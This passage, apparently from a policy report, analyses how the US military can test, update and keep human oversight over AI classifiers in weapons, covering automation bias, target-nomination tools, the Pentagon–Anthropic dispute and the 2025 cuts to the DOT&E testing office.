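
Developers might try to limit what an update changes. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) propose that developers declare, before training, the kinds of input on which the update should change the model's decisions. Testers then run the old and updated models and count the decisions that changed outside that scope. They don't need to know the right answers, because they are only comparing the two models.

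Most of the updates Usama and Qadir tested changed decisions outside their declared scope. The updates adapted language models to subjects such as medicine, or to new policies, and only 7 to 36 percent of the changed decisions fell within that scope. One medical update raised accuracy on other subjects by 1.1 points, so an ordinary accuracy test would have made it look harmless, but 7.7 percent of the answers on those subjects switched between right and wrong.

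The spread was much smaller when the researchers also trained the new model to reproduce the old one's decisions on a sample of other questions. With a few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled examples, they could then certify that no more than 5 percent of decisions outside the scope had changed. That limit is far too loose for the battery, since it would allow changed decisions on 500 of 10,000 friendly aircraft. The experiments used text, mainly multiple-choice questions, so they do not show how far changes would spread in a classifier of images or radar tracks.

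*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to calculate a region around a network's current weights in which every set of weights meets a performance requirement. If retraining moves the weights outside that region, the method moves them back in. The guarantee holds whatever new data the developers use. In the experiments it covers average accuracy on the earlier task, so a retrained classifier could correct 200 errors, make 200 new ones and still satisfy it. The tests used small images and text, and the guarantee doesn't cover conditions missing from the earlier data.

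Testers must also check the software around the classifier. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) examines how to keep a self-driving system working after developers update the perception model that feeds its driving decisions. The battery depends on its classifier in a similar way, because it fires when the classifier's confidence exceeds 95 percent. If a new version gives the same labels but raises its confidence from 93 to 97 percent, the battery will fire at tracks where it used to wait.

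### Two days to retrain, 300 to retest

The directive's requirements for quick reprogramming and for retesting are hard to meet together. Suppose retraining the battery's classifier takes two days. To show that the new version mislabels fewer than 1 in 10,000 friendly aircraft, testers would still need about 30,000 independent flights without an error, which is at least 300 days of traffic at the base. If the developers retrain every month, they will have produced about ten more versions by the time the testers finish testing the first.

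Replaying stored recordings takes far less time, and any program should do it. But old recordings may not include the new aircraft or enemy tactic that prompted the update. Repeated use also weakens the test, because developers who discard every version that fails and field the first one that passes gradually select for success on those recordings.

Evidence from the old version can carry over to some extent. A new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so:

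new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of disagreement

If the old version mislabels at most 1 in 10,000 friendly aircraft, and the old and new versions disagree on at most 1 in 10,000, the new one mislabels at most 2 in 10,000. Testers can look for disagreements in ordinary air traffic with the launchers switched off, and people need to examine only the flights that the two versions label differently. But showing that disagreements are this rare takes another 30,000 flights.

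Waiting for retesting can also be dangerous. If the fielded version labels a new friendly drone as hostile, that drone stays in danger during retesting. Meanwhile, engineers could add a written rule that blocks fire in the drone's corridor. They can check such a rule quickly, but it would also protect an enemy drone that found the corridor.

### What the Pentagon's 2026 policies say

*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), took effect on 8 September. It covers almost all of the department's software, including software embedded in other systems. It describes software as "never done" and calls for testing as "continuous activities, not final gates".

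That seems to conflict with senior review, which a program must pass before it can proceed. But the instruction also requires teams to set measurable benchmarks for each AI capability, verify them before deployment and monitor them in use. It keeps both developmental and operational testing. It has no separate rules for weapons and does not appear to remove the directive's testing duties. A weapons program therefore has to update quickly under one policy while producing evidence of safety under the other.

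The instruction could shorten retesting because it requires operational testers to accept automated results that are validated and realistic enough. But for a learned classifier, much of the difficulty is showing that replayed or simulated tracks are realistic enough. Teams must also have a person approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, a rule that seems meant for code written by AI. A reviewer can't evaluate a million changed weights by reading them, as they could a changed line of code, so the decision to approve them would have to rest on test results.

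The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy includes a project called Open Arsenal. *How the 2026 DoD AI Policy Shifts Defense AI*, a summary by the hardware vendor Sealevel, describes the project as meant to speed up work on "turning intel into weapons in hours, not years". This development goal does not specify how many of those hours would go to testing.

### When does an algorithm "substantially differ"?

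The directive requires a new senior review if changed algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved versions, but it does not define "algorithm" or say how much change is substantial. The battery is exempt, but the question matters for the munition that circles and chooses which radars to attack.

"Algorithm" could mean the network's design and training procedure. Retraining changes neither, so the developers could replace every weight without a new review, even if the munition began to attack different objects. The word could also mean whatever turns an image into a label, in which case every retraining would change the algorithm, and officials would still have to decide which changes were substantial.

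The directive's other clauses suggest an answer in between. Its requirement for quick reprogramming would make little sense if every correction needed another two senior reviews, so an approval presumably allows some retraining. The directive also lists changes in intended targets, operating environments and expected countermeasures as separate grounds for a new review. Retraining the munition to attack missile launchers could require a review on those grounds, even if few weights changed.

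Small changes can also add up. If each of ten updates alters 1 percent of the munition's decisions, up to 10 percent may differ from those of the version officials approved, even though each update looks minor. Testers should therefore compare each new version with the approved version as well as the previous one.

### Approving future changes in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, lets manufacturers seek approval for future changes when they first apply to sell a device. They do this by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the plan's three parts: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating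 and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. Some changes outside the plan still require a new application.

Officials could apply the same idea to the circling munition. The directive ties a new review to the "scope of what was previously approved", and nothing in its text seems to prevent that scope from including later versions. A plan might look like this:

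| Proposed change | Treatment under the plan |
|---|---|
| Retrain on new images of the approved radar types | Allowed if the new version passes the agreed tests |
| Retrain for snow after approval for desert use | New senior review |
| Add missile launchers as targets | New senior review |
| Lower the confidence required for an attack | New senior review |

Such a plan would require officials to decide what "substantially differ" means before anyone was under pressure to field an update. It could limit the number of new errors allowed for each kind of object and require developers to keep the old weights in case the new version failed. It would also have to require tests of behavior the update was not meant to change, since Usama and Qadir found that the effects of narrow updates often spread much further than developers had declared.

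Other parts of medical device regulation would be harder to copy for weapons. The FDA approves devices that others make, whereas the Pentagon buys, tests and approves its own weapons. A hospital can often compare a device's result with a later diagnosis, but an army may never learn what its munition hit. Even medical regulators are still working out how to handle some kinds of AI. In August, the FDA asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, August 2026).

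The biggest difference is that an enemy, unlike a disease, can study the classifier. An enemy who learns that the munition ignores radars under a certain kind of net will start using that net, and the developers will want to retrain at once. A plan written before the war could set a procedure for emergency retraining, but it could not have included tests with that net.

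## Can human judgment catch a learned system's errors?

Officials who cannot get proof that a classifier's errors are rare may still approve the weapon if they expect a person to catch the errors that matter. The Pentagon's directive gives them less support than it seems to. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that requires less supervision than many readers would assume.

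### When people have to exercise judgment

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the standard requires people to be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why a weapon will be used, but it does not require them to control the weapon manually or approve each shot. The primer cites a 2018 US government paper that describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, because the right amount of human judgment varies between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of one weapon.

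People can therefore exercise this judgment long before a shot. The airbase battery's designers exercise it when they choose what its software may fire at, planners when they draw corridors for returning aircraft, and a commander when switching on automatic mode on a night when no friendly flights are due. These decisions limit the harm from a wrong label, but they cannot correct the label on a particular track.

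An early decision can also go out of date. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt for each tank under the original decision.

The directive lets senior officials approve weapons that select and engage targets without an operator, but officials sometimes describe it as stricter than that. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

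Allies use similar wording. A British rule from 2024, quoted in an article in The Cove (2026), an Australian Army professional journal, requires "appropriate human oversight". Wider British policy refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states backed meaningful human control in a joint statement at UN talks on autonomous weapons.

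Supporters of meaningful human control disagree about what it requires, though it sounds stricter than the American standard. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* reports that one early contributor to the idea later said it referred to processes and rules, not physical control of a weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, treat it as an approach to the problem, not a solution. They see an advantage in asking what control people should have, because diplomats may find that easier to negotiate than a definition of autonomy.

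The United States avoids the word "control". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) says American officials find it misleading because it can imply that a weapon needs constant human input. The 2023 revision of the directive deleted several references to control, and an official told civil society groups that this was for technical accuracy. Human Rights Watch argues that "control" is better because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act of stopping a weapon. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) would replace "control" with "command" because it seems paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then limit their autonomy to keep them under control.

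The choice of words would matter for the munition that circles and chooses which radars to attack, because it might fail a test of meaningful human control if nobody could call it off. The wording matters less for the battery, which could satisfy most of these wordings by having a stop button, even if its operator had no way of knowing when to press it.

According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that they receive adequate monitoring data. It would also require the system to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. With a learned classifier, the data would be much easier to record than the logic.

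### Four steps in ten seconds

Suppose the battery's classifier labels a returning friendly jet as a missile. The jet is 5 kilometres away and flying at 250 metres per second, so a missile in its place would arrive in 20 seconds. If the classifier needs 4 seconds to produce the label, and the interceptor has to launch at least 6 seconds before the expected impact, the operator has 10 seconds to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and prevent the shot.

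To notice an error, the operator needs some sign that the label may be wrong. A rules-based battery can show that the track's speed is barely above the threshold, or that the aircraft did not answer an identification query. A learned classifier indicates uncertainty mainly through its confidence score, which can stay high when the label is wrong, as it did in the Air Force's targeting test. If a detector misses an object, no label appears on the screen for the operator to question.

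If the battery shows that it applied the rule "fast, low and heading for the base", an operator who knows the landing pattern can understand why a friendly jet might match it. A learned classifier has no such rule to show. Its designers could highlight the parts of an image that most affected the score, but the operator would still have to work out whether those parts were a good reason for the label.

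Learned components also make errors that no person would make, so operators cannot rely on their own sense of what is hard to recognise. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, gives an example in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). A deep-learning program recognised a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in ordinary poses but misidentified them in unusual ones. One of these poses was a bus on its side, and overturned vehicles are common on a battlefield.

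To overrule a classifier's label, the operator needs evidence from another source, such as a flight plan, a radio call or a second sensor. The operator must also read that evidence correctly, which the crew of the USS Vincennes failed to do when they reported a climbing airliner as descending.

Cummings points out that even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and intervene. Half a second is a small part of a 10-second window, but if five tracks appear at once, the operator has an average of only 2 seconds for each. A stop command sent after launch helps only if the interceptor can receive it and abort.

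The directive's interface rules help most with the last step. The Department of Defense requires displays that show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Such a display would show the operator that the battery was in automatic mode, but the rules do not specifically require it to show that a particular label is doubtful.

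### How many errors would remain?

The share of tracks that end up with a wrong label depends on how many of the machine's errors the operator accepts:

errors left = machine's error rate × share of its errors that the operator accepts

Suppose the machine mislabels 1 percent of tracks. An operator who checks each label independently and catches 90 percent of the errors accepts the other 10 percent:

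1% × 10% = 0.1%

An operator who accepts 80 percent of the errors removes few of them:

1% × 80% = 0.8%

The second operator shows strong automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. The calculation also leaves out correct labels that the operator wrongly overrules. The table adds them for 10,000 tracks, 100 of which the machine mislabels.

| Operator | Machine errors accepted | Correct labels overruled | Total wrong |
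|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Catches 90% of errors | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Accepts 80% of errors | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Catches 90% of errors but overrules 1% of correct labels | 10 | 99 | 109 |

The last operator is good at spotting errors but corrects 90 wrong labels while introducing 99 new ones, leaving more wrong than the machine would have alone. That might still be an improvement if the new mistakes only delayed shots at drones and the corrections saved friendly aircraft.

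Expecting the operator to catch 90 percent of errors also assumes that the tracks people find confusing are unrelated to the ones the machine gets wrong. Suppose half of the machine's errors come from tracks that people find confusing too. If the operator catches 90 percent of the errors on clear tracks and 10 percent of those on confusing ones, the operator misses half of all the errors.

A more accurate machine can make its operator worse at catching errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If developers halve the battery's error rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, but the operator, who now sees fewer errors, catches only 60 percent of them instead of 90, the share of labels left wrong rises from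 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

An operator who accepts 80 percent of the machine's errors fails with a probability of 0.8, far above the Arnold test centre's highest figure for human error, 0.1. Anyone who counts the operator as a safeguard should therefore measure what share of errors the operator catches, using the classifier that the operator will supervise.

Measuring how often an operator catches the machine's errors takes many trials. If the machine errs on 1 percent of tracks, testers need about 10,000 tracks to see 100 errors. If the operator catches 90 of those, the true rate probably lies between about 83 and 94 percent. Testers could save time by inserting extra errors, but an operator who sees ten errors an hour will probably watch more closely than one who sees one a month.

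### What experiments show about automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person saw ten partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds each and identified them by the shape of the wings and tail.

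In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most.

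In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers 6.5 percent of the time, and the others 11.6 percent. The paper's summary table gives higher rates, 14 and 23 percent, but the ratio is similar. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was closer to what the AI deserved.

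The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the comparison group identified 52 percent, about what guessing would produce. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and changing an answer is the right choice when the advice is correct. A low rate of changes may therefore reflect skill at identifying aircraft as much as good calibration.

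Other differences make the comparison uncertain. The surveys were three years apart, the cadets volunteered for a little course credit, and 72 percent of them were men, against 43 percent of the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove military training caused the result. The cadets also had not spent months watching a system that was nearly always right, as a fielded battery's crew might.

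It probably also helped that participants in the experiment made their own choice before they saw any advice. The battery's operator would normally see the classifier's label first. Designers could hide the label until the operator has made a choice, which would make the check more independent but use up much of the 10 seconds.

**Do confidence labels and explanations help?** People in the comparison group changed their answers about as often for advisers described as well tested (11.7 percent) as for those described as still being tested (11.4 percent). The cadets paid more attention to the description. Doing so would be sensible in the field if better-tested systems were more accurate, but in the experiment the advice was right or wrong at random, so the description did not help anyone tell which advice was right. A confidence score on the battery's screen would be just as unhelpful if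 it stayed high when the classifier was wrong.

Romeo and Conti (2025), cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs made users examine the output critically and verify it independently. These findings support giving the battery's operator a second sensor before adding a display of the classifier's reasoning.

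People can also reject correct output from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes shootdown as an example and write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The Navy's investigation supports the narrower claim that Aegis measured the airliner's altitude correctly. Patriot crews made the opposite mistake in 2003, when they trusted the system's false labels. Training operators only to trust machines less, or only to trust them more, would leave one of these problems unsolved.

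### When software nominates the targets

Armies also use AI to find targets for people to approve, and a person then orders an attack with an ordinary weapon. An approver may have more time than a battery's operator, but the software can produce targets faster than people can check them. The American Maven Smart System, for example, combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

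In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. NOTUS reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. One officer approving all of them without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each, while ten officers sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes. We therefore can't tell from the number of attacks alone whether approval was a formality.

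Extra time helps little if the approver has no independent evidence. Early in that war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The NOTUS account does not say that AI nominated the school. But if a tool had done so from an old database, an officer who checked its suggestion against the same database would not have caught the error.

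Much of the public evidence about these tools comes from journalists and armies, and their accounts conflict. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Israel relied heavily on an AI system called Lavender to list suspected militants in Gaza. Officers reportedly approved its recommendations after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, meant to help human analysts, not replace them. It called the published figures baseless. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably wrong. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders chose to accept.

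If that is right, commanders had made an important judgment before any officer looked at a name. Suppose a tool lists 1,000 people and identifies 90 percent of them correctly. An officer who approves the whole list approves 100 mistakes, and one who catches half of the mistakes still approves 50. If the commander had demanded 99 percent accuracy from the tool, only 10 mistakes would remain even if the officer caught none, although the tool would probably miss more real targets.

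The Cove suggests several checks for Australian units that receive targets from an ally's AI. A legal officer would ask whether the unit could identify the target as lawful from evidence independent of the AI. Above a set level of risk, a second person would have to agree to the strike. The unit would flag recommendations from a recently updated model and later review any strikes based on them. The question about independent evidence is probably the most valuable, but all of these checks take time, and the article's scenario gives the commander 90 seconds.

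### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who should decide whether a model may be used without a person in control. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Arms Control Association reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

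The Pentagon then took what the Arms Control Association describes as unprecedented coercive action against Anthropic. According to The Cove, an executive order ended the company's federal contract on 27 February. In interim rulings, a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and an appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's request for an emergency stay on 8 April.

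The Pentagon held that the law should set the limits on how the military uses a model. The official who spoke to NOTUS in June said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the human operator and the chain of command, not with the software. A supplier's restrictions could also stop commanders from using a lawful weapon in circumstances the supplier had not foreseen. On this view, elected governments should make such decisions.

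Anthropic held that its safeguards should stay in the contract even where they ruled out lawful uses. One argument for this is that a model may not be reliable enough for every lawful use, and its supplier may know of weaknesses that the buyer has not yet found. The restriction on fully autonomous weapons also mattered in practice, because US policy does not prohibit them.

Neither position settles whether a weapon is safe to field. The weapon would still have to undergo the directive's tests if the restriction were removed, and keeping the restriction would not show that the model is reliable in its remaining uses. A ban on fully autonomous weapons can still allow a model to nominate targets for a person to approve. If the person approves nearly everything, the model's errors go uncorrected almost as often as they would in an autonomous weapon.

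### Should armed forces certify the weapon instead?

Cummings argues that human control gives false reassurance and that armed forces should concentrate on certifying the weapon. In 1994 two US fighter pilots mistook American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. Someone on a nearby radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller talking to the pilots did not know this. An investigation found 130 contributing human errors. In Cummings's view, giving people little time, too much information and a life-or-death choice is "very far from meaningful human control".

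Cummings proposes certification at two levels. People would first decide whether a target is legitimate and under what conditions a weapon may attack it. Engineers would then have to prove that the weapon can identify and engage that target better than a person could in similar circumstances. In Cummings's view, using a weapon that passed would be more ethical than relying on an error-prone person. Cummings also wants manufacturers to share the burden of proof and lose their legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

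The proposal keeps human judgment but moves it to an earlier stage, much as the American standard allows. People can still make the wrong decision at that stage. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates and reviewers missed the error. Cummings acknowledges this but argues that it is at least clear who is accountable.

A Tomahawk cruise missile meets this standard when its target is a well-mapped building. Weapons that use learned vision against moving or unexpected targets do not, and Cummings wrote in 2019 that engineers did not know how to test them for possible errors. The article therefore supports keeping people in control of those weapons for now. Researchers have since measured large drops in accuracy in unfamiliar scenes, which suggests that this part of the argument still holds.

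*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) warns that time pressure can make human oversight "more formal than meaningful". Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology argues that it is sometimes permissible for armed forces to use weapons that select and attack targets without real-time human oversight. Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) challenges critics who object to autonomous weapons because the weapons are not human.

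*Human-controllable AI* (2025) adopts Cummings's proposal but treats certification as a way to achieve meaningful human control rather than a substitute for it. It also recommends that designers decide from the start which functions belong to the system and which to people. For the battery, that would mean certifying the operator and classifier together and measuring how often the operator catches the errors the classifier actually makes.

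Schwarz and Renic (2025) raise a deeper objection in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, a reply to Heller. They argue that the law of war was designed around human abilities and limits, and that machines cannot understand human contexts or the value of life. If they are right, a lower error rate would not be enough to justify replacing a person with a machine. The objection is strongest for decisions such as whether someone is surrendering, and weaker for intercepting an incoming missile.

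Cummings's "better than a person" test also needs a measured human error rate. The less often crews err, the more error-free trials a classifier would need to show that it errs even less. The crews and the classifier would have to face the same conditions, including time pressure, broken equipment and an enemy trying to deceive them. A classifier that did better on average could still do worse on cases people find easy, such as recognising a bus on its side.

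## Do independent testers have the access and the staff they need?

Testers have to measure how often a weapon's classifier errs and how often its operator notices the errors. Certification assumes that these testers are independent of the developer and have enough access, time and staff.

### Who checks the developer's work

For the imagined airbase battery, the contractor and the Army would run the developmental tests, and the Army Test and Evaluation Command would probably run the operational ones. Its testers do not work for the contractor, but they belong to the service that wants the weapon. The main check from outside the services is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). It oversees operational and live-fire tests across the department, and by law it must approve the operational test plans of every major program, according to GAO.

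Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983. The Project On Government Oversight, an advocacy group, illustrates the need for it with the M16 rifle, which reached troops without adequate testing and jammed in combat. Testers also need enough standing to make others act on their findings. Before the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, tests had shown that the system's software misclassified tracks, but developers never fully corrected the problem.

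### What a learned classifier adds to the work

Replacing the battery's written rules with a trained classifier gives testers more to do and more to ask the developer for.

| What testers need | With written rules | Extra needs with a learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The software | Requirements and code | The trained weights and a record of how developers trained them |
| Data | Tracks on both sides of each threshold | The training data, and labelled field data that the developers have not seen |
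| Staff | Radar engineers, air-defence crews and statisticians | People who can search a network for errors, and people to label data |
| Repeat trials | Tests of whatever a change could affect | A comparison of old and new versions on every kind of target after each retraining |

Testers need the training data partly to check that none of their test images are in it. Suppose the classifier gets 10 percent of new images wrong but has memorised the images it trained on. If half of the test images were also in the training data, the test will show an error rate of 5 percent.

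Testers who have a network's weights can calculate which small changes to an image would most raise the score for the wrong label. They can also try to prove properties of the network, and rerun the exact version involved in an accident. If a vendor only lets them submit images and see the labels, they can still count errors but must search for weak points by trial and error.

Labelling 30,000 tracks takes 1,000 hours if two people each spend one minute on every track. That is about half a working year for one person. Testers can reuse the labels for the next version of the system, but they will need new ones for a new kind of drone or a new theatre of war.

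### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an immediate reorganisation of DOT&E. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" there that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said that the decision was partly triggered by the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the administration's missile-defence project.

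Accounts of the office's size before the cuts differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports a staff of 94, which the order reduced to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. GAO later counted authorised civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 106 of the 126 were filled. The appendix to GAO's June 2026 report lists only 89 posts for May 2025. The other 37 may have belonged to units that the office later abolished.

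The office had 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026, about a third of the original number. The cyber program had regained 9 of its 10 posts, but the land warfare area, which would probably oversee the imagined battery, had fallen from 19 posts to 4 and then risen only to 5.

GAO found that the cuts also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, because work stopped on a support contract and a contractor manages the data repository. The staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they now had more programs, or programs outside their expertise. Military Times reported in July 2026 that they named electronic warfare as one of the gaps. The office also lost its senior deputy directors, who had dealt with the services at a rank roughly equal to a two-star general's. More junior staff took on those roles alongside their existing work, which may make it harder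 for them to insist that a service fix the problems a test finds.

These losses would matter just as much for a battery with handwritten rules. The office also abolished its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which may matter more for learned components. GAO's staffing table lists no area named for AI or autonomy, although people in any area could work on it.

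### 173 programs, and 15 of about 110

DOT&E's oversight list held steady for several years and then fell by about a third, from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff shortages do not explain the whole drop, since GAO found that the office removed some programs because testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, DOT&E now has almost four programs for each authorised civilian post, up from about two before the staff cuts.

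Coverage is thinnest for the middle tier of acquisition, a pathway that lets programs skip some of the usual steps to build prototypes or field weapons quickly. In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on this pathway. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 specifically to oversee more of them. The services test the rest themselves. The law does not explicitly place the pathway under DOT&E's oversight, and the office's staff worry that the services could use it to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require. An upgrade that replaces a battery's rules with a classifier could plausibly take this route, because the battery's hardware would already exist.

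GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. It did not identify a weapon that had reached troops this way, and one would be hard to identify because DOT&E now has fewer people to look for such shortfalls. GAO made no formal recommendations but suggested that Congress consider whether to require oversight of the rapid pathway. Congress had also told DOT&E to report on the reorganisation's effects within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, but the office had not done so by May.

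Outsiders can now see less of the office's work. On 30 July 2026 it removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, which the Pentagon said was meant to strengthen operational security. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes a letter of protest from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross. In the letter, published by Warren's office (2026), they argue that the law requires an unclassified version whenever the annual report is classified. POGO found that anyone who had the addresses could still open the files on the website in mid-August, so removing the links did little to protect any secrets in them.

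### Test policies written for slower programs

In December 2025, before the report on staffing, GAO published an assessment that compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of companies that develop complex products quickly. These companies involve testers from the start, test in repeated cycles and get regular feedback from users. They also use digital twins, detailed computer models of a product that engineers update to match the real one. The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but its policies for major programs and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not.

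The December findings apply to all weapons, but two of them particularly affect learned components. A policy of one large test near the end of development works poorly for a classifier, because its developers may retrain it many times. Testers also often need the contractor's digital twin to create enough scenes, so a program that did not arrange access in its original contract may have to negotiate for it later.

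The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. It accepted that testers should have a say in a program's acquisition strategy, including on access to digital twins, but GAO lists that recommendation as still open. In November 2025, while GAO was finishing its report, Hegseth ordered an overhaul of acquisition that included modernising test facilities and reducing test oversight. Modernised facilities could help testers keep up with frequent retraining, but reduced oversight could leave fewer people to check the results.

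### Who has the right to open the model?

A munition carries its classifier on board, so the Army would physically hold a copy of the weights. But the Army's testers might lack permission to examine them, or the tools to read them. The government's rights to software depend partly on who paid to develop it, so a vendor that trained a model with its own money may be better able to refuse access than one that the Army paid.

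In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials at all five agencies interviewed said that settling who owns data and intellectual property was a challenge when buying AI. Some officials with more established programs thought the government should prioritize owning the data over acquiring the algorithms. That also makes sense for testing, because the Army can use its own labelled data to test any vendor's model, including a replacement, whereas the weights of one model don't help it judge the next.

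The Maven targeting program shows how access can depend on early contracts. The department wanted it quickly and first funded it without well-defined requirements. Officials later found they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. They added performance requirements to later contracts, wrote more specific terms on data rights, and gave several vendors small contracts so that they could test the products before buying more. They also held a two-day meeting on data rights, but staff still wanted more training afterward.

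The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought an AI planning tool through an existing contract to save time, and then could not require the vendor to do further tests after the award. A weapons program that took the same shortcut could also lose the power to require more tests.

GAO found that buying AI as a service is common. Under this arrangement, the vendor runs the model and supplies its outputs, so testers may never receive the weights. The vendor could also change the model after testing ends, unless the contract prevents it. These problems are more likely to affect software that nominates targets from a headquarters than a seeker inside a munition.

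Under government-wide guidance from the White House budget office, contracts should set out who owns what, and agencies that run independent tests should use data that the vendor cannot see and that resembles the data in actual use. This guidance may not bind weapons programs. The Pentagon's own 2024 manual for testers also provides for a hidden test set, and DoD Directive 3000.09 calls for technologies that the relevant staff can audit. These documents give a program good reasons to demand access, but it still has to write that access into the contract.

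Missing data rights caused problems long before AI. GAO had earlier found that they reduced weapons' readiness and raised maintenance costs. Testers who cannot read the code of a rules-based battery can still compare its behaviour with written requirements, but for a learned classifier, the training data and weights may hold most of the available information about what it will do.

### Too few AI specialists

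All five agencies also told GAO that they had too little access to data scientists and software engineers. In another report, GAO found that the Pentagon had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce and had no timeline for doing so. Until the Pentagon knows how many AI specialists it has, it will find it hard to assign enough of them to testing.

A more recent review, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), found that 29 of 64 lines of effort were unfinished and that 3 of 10 posts in the Responsible AI Division were filled. GAO's text confirms the total of 64. Two accounts of the full report, EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), give the same values for the other figures. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) also gives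 the same staffing figure.

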